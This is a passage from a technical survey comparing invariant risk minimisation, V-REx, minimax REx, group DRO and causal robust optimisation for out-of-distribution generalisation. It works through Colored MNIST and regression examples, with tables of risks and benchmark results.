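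The proof is by counting dimensions. If a classifier satisfied the IRM condition in training without being truly invariant, the representation would have to map each of these vectors to zero. But a representation of rank $r$ maps only a $(d-r)$-dimensional space to zero, and the vectors span more dimensions than that.

Almost any set of covariance matrices satisfies the spanning condition if there are enough environments, but two random halves of one dataset don't, because they have the same distribution.

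Fewer environments can be enough. In the regression example, the IRMv1 penalty on the predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ is zero when

$$\sigma^2\,(a^2+2ab+2b^2-a-2b) + b^2 = 0$$

This can hold for both $\sigma^2=10$ and $\sigma^2=20$ only if $b=0$ and $a$ is 0 or 1. The predictor with $a=0$ always outputs zero and has the higher loss, so IRM finds the causal predictor $X_1$ from two environments, although the theorem would require four. *Against All Likelihood* (2026) uses this example to argue that looking for invariance recovers the process that generates the data. That is true in this example, but the later critiques of IRM concern cases where looking for invariance fails to recover that process.

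### How many environments are enough

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied classification with labels $y=\pm1$ and two kinds of features:

$$z_c \sim N(y\,\mu_c,\ \sigma_c^2 I), \qquad z_e \sim N(y\,\mu_e,\ \sigma_e^2 I)$$

The core features $z_c$ relate to the label in the same way in every environment, while the mean and variance of the $d_e$ environmental features $z_e$ change between environments. If the input is a linear function of both, then under mild conditions IRM finds the best classifier that uses only core features when there are more than $d_e$ training environments. When there are $d_e$ or fewer, and the means of $z_e$ in those environments are linearly independent, some classifier that also uses environmental features meets the IRM condition in every training environment. IRM selects this classifier because it has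 a lower training risk than the one that uses only core features.

In an invented example, this happens when two environmental features each have variance 1 and their means are $(2,1)$ in one environment and $(1,2)$ in the other. Each feature looks unstable on its own, but their sum has mean 3 in both environments, so its best coefficient is the same in both. In a new environment with means $(-1,-1)$, the sum predicts the wrong label. A third training environment with means $(1,1)$ would have exposed the problem, because no combination of the two features has the same non-zero mean in all three.

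Rosenfeld and colleagues also criticise the earlier guarantee because it does not relate the rank of the representation to the objective that IRM minimises. Images could have far more environmental features than the number of environments anyone has collected.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella et al., 2021) gives a more optimistic result for inputs and labels that take finitely many values. If the distribution is an analytic function of some parameters (one that equals a power series around every point), almost any two environments are enough to identify every predictor that is invariant across the whole family of environments. This result covers an idealised Colored MNIST in which the input is only one bit for shape and one for colour.

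The two results are compatible. A finite set of inputs can be grouped into features in only finitely many ways, so an accidental match between two environments is very unlikely. With continuous features, a model can adjust a direction until the environments match, as in the example with the sum. The two-environment result also applies only to the full IRM condition. For the linear version behind IRMv1, Kamath and colleagues' general proof needs a continuous range of training environments.

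### Nonlinear models

For nonlinear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a predictor that looks invariant in training but isn't. It uses only the core features near the training data, but everywhere else it also uses the environmental features and makes the same predictions as ERM.

In high dimensions, almost all of an environment's data lie within a certain distance of its mean, so very few training examples fall into the second region. With 1,000 environmental features and one choice of radius, their share is at most about $3\times10^{-14}$. The IRM penalty is therefore also tiny. In a test environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means, nearly every example falls into the second region. If the correlations there are also reversed strongly enough, the error can be above 97%.

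This proves that the penalty does not rule out such a predictor, but not that training a network would find one. Kamath and colleagues point out that the construction needs environments that barely overlap, so that the features can in effect encode where the training data are. Norman and Meir cite a 2023 result by Toyota and Fukumizu that the IRM objective leads to robust solutions under suitable assumptions. Still, Rosenfeld and colleagues' construction rules out any general guarantee for nonlinear models, and they show that V-REx and similar methods have the same problem.

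### Predictors that IRMv1 wrongly accepts

Kamath and colleagues found a different fault that adding environments cannot fix. They changed the two-bit version of Colored MNIST so that shape is the better predictor. Shape is wrong 10% of the time in every environment, while colour is wrong 20% of the time in one training environment and 25% in the other. Let the model output $p$ when shape and colour both indicate label 1, and $q$ when shape indicates 1 but colour indicates $-1$, with the signs reversed for the opposite inputs.

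For squared loss, the gradient in the IRMv1 penalty is a linear function of colour's error rate. If the gradient is zero at two different error rates, it is zero at all of them, so further environments add no information. Setting it to zero leaves four solutions. Two are expected, $p=q=0$ and $p=q=0.8$, and ignore colour. The other two use colour, and one of them, $p=0.956$ and $q=0.294$, has the lowest training loss of the four.

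| Predictor | Loss, training environment 1 | Loss, training environment 2 | Loss when colour is wrong 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Full IRM | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Linear IRM (IRMv1 with unlimited $\lambda$) | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

Linear IRM depends more on colour than ERM does and has a higher test loss. The penalty does not detect this because a single number $w$ can only rescale all outputs together. In the first environment, the best outputs are 0.946 when the two features agree and 0.385 when they disagree. The linear IRM predictor's output is slightly too large when they agree and too small when they disagree. Enlarging both outputs would worsen the first and improve the second, and these effects cancel exactly. The full IRM condition would detect the error because it compares the model with classifiers that can change each output separately.

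Arjovsky and colleagues foresaw that some non-invariant predictors would have zero penalty, but they expected minimising the average loss to rule them out. In this example, one of these predictors has the lowest average loss of all those with zero penalty. The extra solutions exist only when shape is wrong less than about 14.6% of the time, so they do not occur in the original Colored MNIST, where shape is wrong 25% of the time.

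Kamath and colleagues also trained neural networks on image versions of both problems. IRMv1 had a clearly lower test loss than ERM on the original problem, and the two methods did about equally well on the modified one, so the failure was milder than in theory.

They also found two problems with the full IRM condition. First, two predictors can both satisfy it and still have different risks in new environments, and IRM picks the one with the lower training risk. Second, with a finite sample, small random differences between environments usually leave no exactly invariant predictor except a constant, so the penalty has to be strong enough to remove the shortcut but weak enough to tolerate sampling noise.

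### Making IRM easier to train

The IRMv1 penalty is not convex. For the single-feature model above with $\rho_e=0.5$, it is zero at $c=0$ and $c=0.5$, with a local maximum at $c=0.25$. If $\lambda$ is very large, a model that starts with $c$ below 0.25 ends up ignoring even the core feature.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) replaces the gradient penalty with a game between environments. Each environment gets its own classifier, and the model predicts with their average. Training updates the classifiers in turn, each to lower the averaged model's risk in its own environment. At a Nash equilibrium, changing one classifier alone cannot lower the risk in its environment. Since such a change can move the average to any allowed classifier, the average must be optimal in every environment, which is the IRM condition. The proof allows nonlinear classifiers,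 provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed. Ahuja and colleagues report accuracy similar to or better than IRMv1's, with much less variation between runs.

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?*, tested seven IRM-type methods and found that a common training practice had distorted comparisons between them. Most earlier experiments on Colored MNIST computed each update from all 50,000 training images. Using batches of 1,024 instead raised the seven methods' average accuracy from 67.0% to 68.4% and removed most of the differences between them.

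Earlier experiments had also used a single test environment, in which colour is wrong 90% of the time, and the game method beat IRMv1 there. But across 19 environments, with colour wrong between 5% and 95% of the time, the game method's accuracy varied by 8.8 points and IRMv1's by 3.4.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two approaches. Their method gives each environment its own classifier, averages the classifiers, and penalises the gradient of each environment's risk at the average. On three datasets with less artificial shifts, it beat IRMv1 by 0.9 to 1.4 points but beat ERM by at most one point.

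IRMv1 also has a more basic problem, similar to group DRO's, with networks that fit every training example. Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, proved that if the total training loss is at most $\delta$, the squared gradient in every environment is at most $2L\delta$, where $L$ is an upper bound on how fast the gradient changes with $w$. A network with almost no training loss therefore has almost no IRMv1 penalty, whichever features it uses. Norman and Meir cite a related 2022 result by Wald and colleagues that fitting the training data perfectly rules out invariance.

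Yoshida and Slavakis square the gradient for each example before averaging, then penalise either the variance of these averages across environments or an exaggerated version of the largest one. They report better accuracy than other IRM variants on four image datasets. But the same inequality applies to individual examples if their losses are smooth enough, so the new penalty also falls to zero when the training loss does, and can help only before then.

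Other fixes address narrower problems. *Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025) lets the strength of the penalty depend on the features. One part of training lowers the objective and another strengthens the penalty. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes a method that limits how much information the features carry, for cases where the core features completely determine the label. It also cites a 2021 case study of language inference in which IRM gained little over ERM.

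### V-REx and the easiest environment

V-REx drops the separate classifier and penalises differences in risk. Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, define it for $m$ environments as

$$\min_\theta\; \beta\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R_1(\theta),\dots,R_m(\theta)\big) + \sum_{e=1}^m R_e(\theta)$$

V-REx with a penalty weight of $\beta=0$ is equivalent to ERM when all environments are the same size. "Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)" also describes a minimax version, which extends group DRO by allowing negative weights, but reports that the variance penalty was simpler and more effective.

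The gradient of this objective multiplies the gradient of each environment's risk by

$$1 + \frac{2\beta}{m}\,(R_e - \bar R)$$

where $\bar R$ is the average risk. This weight can be negative when an environment's risk is below average. In Colored MNIST, the colour rule has error rates of 10% and 20%. If one treats these as the risks, the weight on the easier environment is $1-0.05\beta$, so above $\beta=20$ a training step tries to raise the risk there.

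This makes sense if the shift between the training environments may continue in the same direction. The colour rule's error rate rises to 90% at test, while the shape rule's stays at 25%, so accepting 25% in both training environments prevents the large increase. With these error rates, the V-REx objective is lower for the shape rule once $\beta$ is above 80.

V-REx reached 68.7% test accuracy on Colored MNIST and IRMv1 reached 66.9%, a difference within the variation between runs. Both figures come from settings chosen using the test environment.

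Krueger and colleagues also proved that equal risks can identify causes. In a linear model with squared loss, suppose that interventions in the training environments set each input variable to three different values. The risk of any non-causal predictor is then a quadratic function of the value to which one variable is set. A quadratic can take the same value at most twice, so only the causal predictor has equal risk in every environment. The proof requires that the inputs include all causes of $Y$, that environments differ only through interventions on the inputs, and that $Y$ is equally noisy for all input values.

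### When noise looks like underfitting

A high risk can mean that the model has learned an environment badly, or that the labels there are harder to predict. V-REx treats both the same way. In the regression example, the risk of $aX_1+bX_2$ is

$$\sigma^2\big[(1-a-b)^2+(1-b)^2\big] + b^2$$

The risk is equal in both environments only if the bracket is zero, which requires $a=0$ and $b=1$. A very strong V-REx penalty therefore selects the predictor that relies entirely on $X_2$. That predictor has a risk of 1 in both training environments and fails completely when $X_2$ changes. The causal predictor has risks of 10 and 20, which differ only because $Y$ is noisier in the second environment.

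*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) works through other versions of this regression, in which different variances change between environments.

| What changes between environments | Predictor with the lowest equal risk |
|---|---|
| Noise in $X_2$ | $X_1$ (the cause) |
| Variance of $X_1$ and noise in $X_2$ | $X_1$ |
| Noise in $Y$ | $X_2$ (the effect) |
| Variance of $X_1$ and noise in $Y$ | $X_2$ |
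| Noise in $X_2$ and noise in $Y$ | None |

V-REx thus works when the shortcut's noise changes between environments and fails when the label's noise changes. Subtracting a baseline from each environment's risk, as some versions of group DRO do, would fix the failure in the example. With baselines of 10 and 20, the causal predictor has the lowest risk of all predictors whose risks are equal across environments. But choosing these baselines requires knowing how noisy each environment is.

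Krueger and colleagues acknowledge the weakness and report that IRM did well and V-REx badly on tasks where the noise differs between environments. They reply that V-REx copes better than IRM when the distribution of inputs also changes. They made three versions of Colored MNIST in which the environments also differ in the mix of classes, digits or shades of colour. V-REx beat IRM on all three.

They then tried 340 random settings at each level of imbalance. In the harder cases, no IRM setting did better than chance, while V-REx did better than chance in 4.4% of trials for classes, 23.7% for digits and 2.0% for shades.

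### Removing a shortcut or only shrinking it

The strength of the penalty matters for all these methods, and recent theory explains why they respond to it differently. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, analyse a model whose coefficient on a feature is the product of two weights. They distinguish penalties by whether the leading term is of second or fourth order in those weights. With strengths $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ for the two types, the final size of the coefficient is

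$$\frac{\max\big(0,\ |a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{m+\lambda_4\gamma}$$

Here $a$ is how strongly the feature predicts the label, $\gamma$ is how much it varies between environments, $\mu$ is the strength of weight decay, and $m$ is the curvature of the ordinary loss. Raising $\lambda_2$ eventually makes the coefficient exactly zero, whereas raising $\lambda_4$ shrinks it, but never to zero.

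Suppose $\mu=0.1$ and $m=1$, the shortcut has $a=0.7$ and $\gamma=1$, and the core feature has $a=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.02$. Any $\lambda_2$ between 4.8 and 120 removes the shortcut and keeps the core feature. With $\lambda_4=10$ instead, the shortcut's coefficient falls from 0.6 to 0.055.

Wang and colleagues place penalties that match feature means in the first type and those that match only feature covariances in the second. V-REx behaves like the second type in Colored MNIST. If colour is the only feature and the loss is half the squared error, the coefficient on colour is $0.7/(1+\beta/100)$, which is still 0.35 at $\beta=100$.

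The formula treats $\gamma$ as known, but Wang and colleagues point out that a finite number of training environments does not determine it without further assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature can look invariant if the environments never vary it. Its measured $\gamma$ is then zero, so neither type of penalty affects it, however strong the penalty is.

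## How the assumptions differ

Training data cannot show how the test data will differ, so each method must make an assumption about the difference. Group DRO assumes that the test distribution is a mixture of the training groups. Invariance penalties assume that some relation between input and label holds everywhere, and that the training environments vary enough to reveal which relations do not. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* describes generalising to mixtures of the training distributions as interpolation, because every mixture lies inside their convex hull. Invariance penalties aim to extrapolate to test distributions that may lie outside it.

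Many researchers believe that ERM interpolates well but extrapolates badly, and that extrapolation is much harder than interpolation. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (2021) points out that these beliefs rest on intuition rather than mathematics. For the two running examples, at least, we can calculate what each assumption covers and what we lose by making it.

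### When an effect of the label changes

In the regression example from the IRM paper, $X_1$ causes $Y$ and $Y$ causes $X_2$, and the variance $\sigma^2$ is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other. Suppose that at test time somebody fixes $X_2$ at a value $c$, so that it no longer depends on $Y$. The risk of the predictor $aX_1+bX_2$ is then

$$\sigma^2\big[(1-a)^2+1\big]+b^2c^2$$

Group DRO fits the noisier environment, which gives $a=1/21$ and $b=20/21$. Its training risks are $410/441=0.93$ and $420/441=0.95$. The table compares it with the other predictors. The V-REx row shows the limit as the penalty grows, and the last two columns use $\sigma^2=10$.

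| Predictor | Weight on $X_1$ | Weight on $X_2$ | Risk, $\sigma^2=10$ | Risk, $\sigma^2=20$ | Risk, $X_2$ fixed at 0 | Risk, $X_2$ fixed at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 18.8 | 106.7 |
| Group DRO | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 19.1 | 109.8 |
| V-REx | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20 | 120 |
| Causal | 1 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

The causal predictor's training risk is at least ten times that of any of the other predictors, but it is the only one whose risk stays the same whatever value $X_2$ takes. V-REx can't select it at any penalty strength, because the predictor that uses only $X_2$ has both a lower average risk and a lower variance of risks.

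Arjovsky and colleagues write that robust learning works well for values of $\sigma$ between those used in training, while IRM works well for all values. But changing $\sigma^2$ alone does little harm to group DRO's predictor. Its risk is $(\sigma^2+400)/441$, so at $\sigma^2=1{,}000$ its risk is only 3.2, compared with 1,000 for the causal predictor. The causal predictor has the lower risk only when $\sigma^2$ is below 0.91.

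The main danger is a change in how $X_2$ arises, and its size matters. Suppose $X_2$ still follows $Y$, but with noise of variance $s^2$ instead of 1. At $\sigma^2=10$, group DRO's predictor has the lower risk until $s^2$ reaches 11. Relying on the cause therefore helps only if $X_2$ can change a lot, and in this example it gives much higher risk when $X_2$ does not change.

Arjovsky and colleagues define the goal as the lowest worst-case risk over all valid interventions. A valid intervention may change the equations for $X_1$ and $X_2$ almost arbitrarily and may vary the noise in $Y$ within a finite range, but it must leave the expected value of $Y$ given its causes unchanged and must not create a causal loop. Since $X_2$ can then take any value, every predictor that uses it has unbounded worst-case risk. The causal predictor is best because of this choice of uncertainty set. If the set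 contained only different values of $\sigma^2$, with a large enough maximum, predicting from $X_2$ would be far better.

### Two ways of grouping the coloured digits

In Colored MNIST, whether group DRO learns colour or shape depends only on the choice of groups. With environment groups, the worst-group error is 20% for a classifier that uses colour and 25% for one that uses shape, so group DRO learns colour. With attribute groups, the colour classifier's worst-group error rises to 100% while the shape classifier's stays at 25%, so group DRO learns shape.

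With attribute groups, no rule that combines colour and shape can do better than shape alone. Among the red digits, shape indicates the correct label 75% of the time for either label. Any rule's error rates on the two labels must then add up to at least 50%, so at least one of them is 25% or more.

Qiao and Low (2024), in *Understanding Domain Generalization*, describe each environment as a mixture of the attribute groups with its own proportions. Group DRO over attribute groups covers every such mixture, while group DRO over two training environments covers only mixtures of those two.

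V-REx could use attribute groups as its environments, since shape has equal error in all four, but IRM could not, because it needs environments that each contain both labels. Every attribute group contains a single label, so the best classifier within a group always outputs that label. The IRM condition would require the same classifier to be best in all four groups, which is possible only if the features separate the two labels perfectly. Shape does not, because a quarter of the labels are flipped at random.

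Arjovsky and colleagues give a related warning that splitting one large dataset into environments by an arbitrary variable can create new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation.

### Extrapolating with negative weights

Minimax REx, the other version of risk extrapolation, links the two families. It takes group DRO over environments and lets the weights go below zero, down to a bound $\lambda_{\min}$:

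$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\sum_{e=1}^m\lambda_eR_e(\theta)=(1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_eR_e(\theta)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^mR_e(\theta)$$

A bound of zero gives group DRO. As the bound falls towards minus infinity, minimax REx forces all the risks to be equal. For two environments, the objective simplifies to

$$\frac{R_1+R_2}{2}+\Big(\frac12-\lambda_{\min}\Big)\,|R_1-R_2|$$

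The methods differ in how much they add to the average risk. A bound of $1/2$ adds nothing, which gives ERM when the environments are of equal size. Group DRO adds half the difference between the risks, and a negative bound adds more than half. V-REx penalises the square of the difference instead.

With error rates as risks, the colour rule scores $0.20-0.1\lambda_{\min}$ on Colored MNIST and the shape rule scores 0.25. The shape rule has the lower score, and is therefore preferred, when $\lambda_{\min}$ is below $-0.5$. The next table shows which test distributions each choice covers, by the share of digits whose colour does not match the label.

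| Method | Mismatched share covered | Worst error, colour | Worst error, shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, environment groups | 10% to 20% | 20% | 25% |
| Minimax REx, bound $-0.5$ | 5% to 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Minimax REx, bound $-1$ | 0% to 30% | 30% | 25% |
| Minimax REx, bound $-7$ | Up to 90% | 90% | 25% |
| Group DRO, attribute groups | 0% to 100% | 100% | 25% |

The uncertainty set includes the test environment, where 90% of the colours are mismatched, only if it allows weights of 8 and $-7$. But a lower bound of $-1$ on the weights is enough to select the shape rule, whose error is 25% in every row. An invariant predictor can therefore keep the same error far outside the uncertainty set used to select it.

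A trained network can use both cues to varying degrees, so the change is gradual. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* compares V-REx networks trained on Colored MNIST with different penalty weights. A weight of $\beta=100$ gave the lowest worst-case risk over the two training environments, so that network would be the best of them under the group DRO objective. Stronger penalties raised the training risks but made the network rely less on colour.

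Negative weights can describe impossible data. With a bound of $-7$, the set also includes the weights $-7$ and 8 in the opposite order, which imply that $-60\%$ of the digits have mismatched colours. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation* leaves open how such negative probabilities affect the solution. Subtracting one convex function from another also need not give a convex function, so the convergence guarantee for group DRO may no longer hold.

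Extrapolation also works only along the directions in which the training environments differ, and two environments give only one direction. If they differ in how reliably colour predicts the label, extrapolating from them offers no particular protection against other changes, such as thicker pen strokes.

This also explains why REx fails in the regression example. In both training environments, $X_2$ is $Y$ plus noise of variance 1. Any combination of the two environments, with positive or negative weights, preserves this relation, so minimax REx does not cover changes in how $X_2$ arises. IRM works because it uses the best prediction of $Y$ from $X_2$, which depends on $\sigma^2$, and $\sigma^2$ differs between the environments.

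### Changes in the mix of inputs

Environments can also differ only in how often each input occurs, while the relation between input and label stays the same. The full input then satisfies the IRM condition, so IRM has nothing to remove and should do no better than ERM. Group DRO and REx can still help because they give more weight to inputs with high loss, which matters when the model is too limited to fit every input well.

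An example adapted from the REx paper, with invented losses, shows the difference between these two. A model has to guess whether an item is cheap or costly without any information about it. The loss is 1 for calling a cheap item costly and 3 for calling a costly item cheap. Costly items make up 5% of one training environment and 15% of the other.

Group DRO always guesses "cheap", which gives risks of 0.15 and 0.45 in the two training environments. Guessing "cheap" only a quarter of the time would give a risk of 0.75 whatever the mix of items, so requiring equal risks leads to this second rule. Its risk is higher in both training environments but lower once costly items exceed 25% of the total. At 50%, its risk is still 0.75, compared with 1.5 for always guessing "cheap".

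Group DRO also finds the second rule if the groups are cheap and expensive items instead of environments. In this example, as in Colored MNIST, extrapolating from coarse environment labels gives the same answer as interpolating between finer groups. Extrapolation is useful when nobody has recorded the finer labels, but it depends on the proportions differing between the training environments.

### Baselines for unequal noise

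REx also fails in the regression example because it treats the extra noise in one environment as model error. *Invariant causal prediction*, an older statistical method that looks for variables whose prediction errors have the same distribution in every environment, fails for the same reason.

Subtracting a baseline from each environment's risk can correct for this, but the result depends heavily on the baseline. For each baseline, the table gives the weight that group DRO puts on $X_2$, followed by the lowest-risk predictor among those whose adjusted risks are equal. V-REx selects this predictor when its penalty is very strong.

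| Baseline | Values | Group DRO's weight on $X_2$ | Predictor with equal adjusted risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 and 0 | 0.952 | $X_2$ |
| Lowest risk of any linear model in that environment | 0.909 and 0.952 | 0.934 | $0.066X_1+0.934X_2$ |
| Variance of $Y$ | 20 and 40 | 0.909 | 0 or $2X_1$ |
| Noise in $Y$ given $X_1$ | 10 and 20 | 0.909 | $X_1$ |

Group DRO relies on $X_2$ with every baseline. Requiring equal adjusted risks leads to the causal predictor only with the last baseline, which is the causal predictor's own risk, so choosing it seems to require already knowing that predictor. An independent estimate of the noise, perhaps from measuring $Y$ repeatedly under the same conditions, would avoid this circularity.

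The second baseline, which measures how well a model can do in each environment, does not help here because the best model in each training environment uses the shortcut.

With the last baseline, minimax REx selects exactly the causal predictor once its bound is $-1$ or lower. At that bound it considers the weights 2 and $-1$, and the adjusted risk becomes

$$2(R_1-10)-(R_2-20)=b^2$$

This is the risk in an imaginary environment with $\sigma^2=0$, where $X_1$ and $Y$ never vary and $X_2$ is pure noise, so any weight on $X_2$ adds error. Neither the baselines nor the negative weights would be enough alone. V-REx with the same baselines comes close, putting a weight of about 0.003 on $X_2$ at $\beta=100$.

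IRM needs no baseline in this example because the best coefficient on $X_1$ stays at 1 even though the variance of $Y$'s noise changes. Other kinds of noise can remove this advantage. If one environment in Colored MNIST had 25% of its labels flipped and the other 10%, a digit's shape would indicate the label with a probability of 75% in the first and 90% in the second. The best probability estimates would differ, so shape would violate the IRM condition, as colour does.

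### A stable effect can beat the cause

A robust model should not always predict from causes, though the regression example may suggest that it should. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which ten binary causes determine $Y$, except that hidden noise flips it 20% of the time. A variable $W$ predicts this noise almost perfectly in the two training domains but is useless in the test domain. In every domain, another variable, $Z$, equals $Y$ 90% of the time and $W$ otherwise.

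| The classifier uses | Error, training domain 1 | Error, training domain 2 | Error, test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and $W$ | 1% | 4% | 49% |
| The causes only | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| $Z$ only | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier that uses only the causes has the same error everywhere, but predicting from $Z$ is much better everywhere. $Z$ is an effect of $Y$, as $X_2$ was in the regression example, but here the process that produces $Z$ does not change.

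Jalaldoust and colleagues decide which effects are safe by starting from a selection diagram, a causal graph that also marks which variables may arise differently in different domains. They train neural networks to model how each variable arises, and share the parameters of any process that the diagram marks as stable. They then search for the test distribution with the highest risk among those compatible with the diagram and the training data. The classifier that uses the causes and $W$ has a worst-case error of 90%.

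They also applied this search to Colored MNIST, using a diagram that lets the link between label and colour change. A random guess has a risk of 0.5.

| Classifier | Worst-case risk |
|---|---|
| ERM | 0.95 |
| Group DRO | 0.90 |
| IRM | 0.65 |
| Trained on grey digits | 0.25 |

The ranking fits the assumptions, but IRM's figure is much worse than its usual test results suggest. Jalaldoust and colleagues explain that they search for the worst domain instead of using one fixed test domain.

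That explanation seems incomplete. If only the mismatched share changes, a network's expected error is linear in that share, so one can extrapolate from earlier published training and test results to a share of 100%. This gives errors of about 0.92 for ERM and 0.87 for group DRO, close to those in the table, but only about 0.34 for IRM. The IRM network in this comparison probably relied more on colour than the original one, whose settings Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen using the test environment.

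The search also leads to a training method, causal robust optimisation, which repeats two steps:

1. Find the worst compatible test distribution for the current classifier and generate data from it.
2. Use group DRO to train a new classifier on all the generated datasets so far.

On Colored MNIST, the first generated dataset linked green almost perfectly to label 1, so the next classifier learned colour. The second dataset reversed the link. With both datasets as groups, a classifier that relied on colour would fail on one of them, so the third classifier learned shape, with a worst-case risk of about 0.25. In the example with ten causes, the method chose $Z$.

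Group DRO solves the problem it failed on with the original environments once the groups represent the changes that matter. The diagram supplies the information needed to form these groups. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison with the other methods unequal, since none of them can use a diagram. The guarantee also requires a correct diagram, which may be hard to draw for photographs or text.

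### Noisy labels and memorisation

So far, the comparison has treated risks as known. With a finite training set, a large network can memorise exceptions, and Qiao and Low show that random errors in the labels then make shortcuts more attractive to ERM. Suppose that the shortcut agrees with the true label in a share $\gamma$ of $n$ examples, the core feature always does, and a share $\eta$ of the labels is then flipped. The two rules have to memorise these numbers of examples:

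| Rule | Examples to memorise |
|---|---|
| Core feature | $n\eta$ |
| Shortcut | $n[(1-\gamma)(1-\eta)+\gamma\eta]$ |

A model that uses the shortcut must memorise $n(1-\gamma)(1-2\eta)$ more examples than one that uses the core feature. With 1,000 examples, $\gamma=0.99$ and clean labels, the difference is ten. With 25% of the labels flipped, the model must memorise 255 examples if it uses the shortcut and 250 if it uses the core feature, so the difference falls to five.

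The theorem concerns linear classifiers with many more parameters than examples. Gradient descent favours the solution with the smallest parameters, which relies on the shortcut if using the shortcut takes sufficiently smaller parameters than using the core feature. More data makes this condition harder to meet. In Qiao and Low's simulations with $\gamma=0.99$, ERM was almost perfect on the minority without noise, and its error there rose steadily as they added noise.

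Invariance penalties hinder memorisation to some extent. For a single example, the IRMv1 penalty multiplies the ordinary gradient by a factor that can become negative. At $\lambda=100$, the factor is negative when the model gives the recorded label a probability between about 50% and 78%, so a training step makes the model less confident in that label. Above that range the factor is positive again, so the penalty can hinder the model from memorising an example but does not undo memorisation that has already happened. Qiao and Low found a similar effect for V-REx.

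Group DRO has no such barrier and only slows memorisation for a while by concentrating on the worst group. On Colored MNIST with added label noise, it was well ahead of ERM after 5,000 training steps and slightly behind IRM and V-REx. After 20,000 steps with 25% noise, group DRO and ERM had both memorised the noisy labels, while IRM and V-REx had largely avoided doing so.

The advantage did not extend to photographs. Qiao and Low split Waterbirds and CelebA into two environments each, putting one third of the minority examples in the first and two thirds in the second. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

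| Method | Waterbirds, clean | Waterbirds, 10% noise | CelebA, clean | CelebA, 10% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 81.5 | 64.6 | 71.7 | 65.4 |
| Group DRO | 82.6 | 65.6 | 71.9 | 61.7 |
| IRM | 78.5 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 62.4 |
| V-REx | 78.3 | 66.6 | 73.9 | 69.9 |

V-REx has the highest accuracy in both noisy columns, but its lead on Waterbirds is only one point. IRM is behind ERM in both. Qiao and Low suggest that pretrained networks need so few training steps that they memorise little, and that the environments may be too similar. The second explanation fits the group sizes in Waterbirds. A rule that uses only the background is wrong on about 3.4% of the images in one environment and 6.6% in the other, compared with 10% and 20% for colour in Colored MNIST. This small difference provides only a weak signal for an invariance penalty. Group DRO has the same difficulty here, since the background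 is a good predictor in both environments.

### The assumptions side by side

All of these methods need some overlap between training and test data. *From Approximation to Emergence* gives a short proof. Suppose some kind of input occurs at test time but never in training. Two problems can then have identical training data but opposite labels on those inputs, and no method that uses only the training data can be right on both. Any prediction on such inputs therefore depends on an assumption about the form of the relation between inputs and labels. IRM, for instance, can extend the relation between $X_1$ and $Y$ to larger values of $X_1$ only because the model is linear.

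The two methods need different kinds of overlap between training and test data. Group DRO needs training examples of every group that will matter at test time. An invariance method may work in a new environment if the core feature has the same relationship to the label there and the shortcut's relationship to the label varied across the training environments.

| Method | Labels needed | Support needed in training | Unequal noise | Cost if the assumption fails |
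|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, attribute groups | Spurious attribute for each example | Examples of every relevant combination of label and attribute | The noisiest group can dominate; baselines help if they are accurate | No protection for missing groups or for changes within a group |
| Group DRO, environment groups | Environment | Environments whose mixtures include the test distribution | As above | The model may keep the shortcut, as with colour |
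| IRM | Environment | Both labels in each environment, and a shortcut whose relation to the label varies | Harmless if the best prediction stays the same; harmful if label-flip rates differ | The model may keep a shortcut that looks stable or drop a useful feature |
| V-REx and minimax REx | Environment | Risk differences that reveal the direction of the later shift | Mistaken for a failure of the model, unless baselines correct it | Training risk rises, and the model may still choose the shortcut, as with $X_2$ |
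| Causal robust optimisation | Environment and a selection diagram | Enough data to model the processes marked as stable | Depends on which processes the diagram allows to change | A wrong diagram gives a wrong worst case |

The same environment labels can thus suit one method and not the other. If the environments are subpopulations whose proportions will change, *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends a worst-group objective. If the environments result from changes that affect the shortcut but not the core relation, an invariance objective makes more sense. If the data were divided for reasons unrelated to the later shift, either method may make the model robust to the wrong kind of shift.

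## Results on unseen domains

Three large benchmarks compare group DRO with invariance penalties and ERM under one tuning protocol. All the methods get the same domain labels, so group DRO treats each training domain as a group. Most of the tests use domains absent from training, and in most of those tests neither group DRO nor the invariance penalties beat ERM.

### How DomainBed works

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, built the DomainBed benchmark because earlier papers had used different datasets, networks and tuning practices, which made their results hard to compare. It covers fourteen methods and seven image datasets:

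- Colored MNIST, with its three environments as the domains.
- Rotated MNIST, with handwritten digits at six angles.
- PACS, with 9,991 photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches in seven classes.
- VLCS, with photographs from four older datasets.
- OfficeHome, with 65 kinds of object in four styles.
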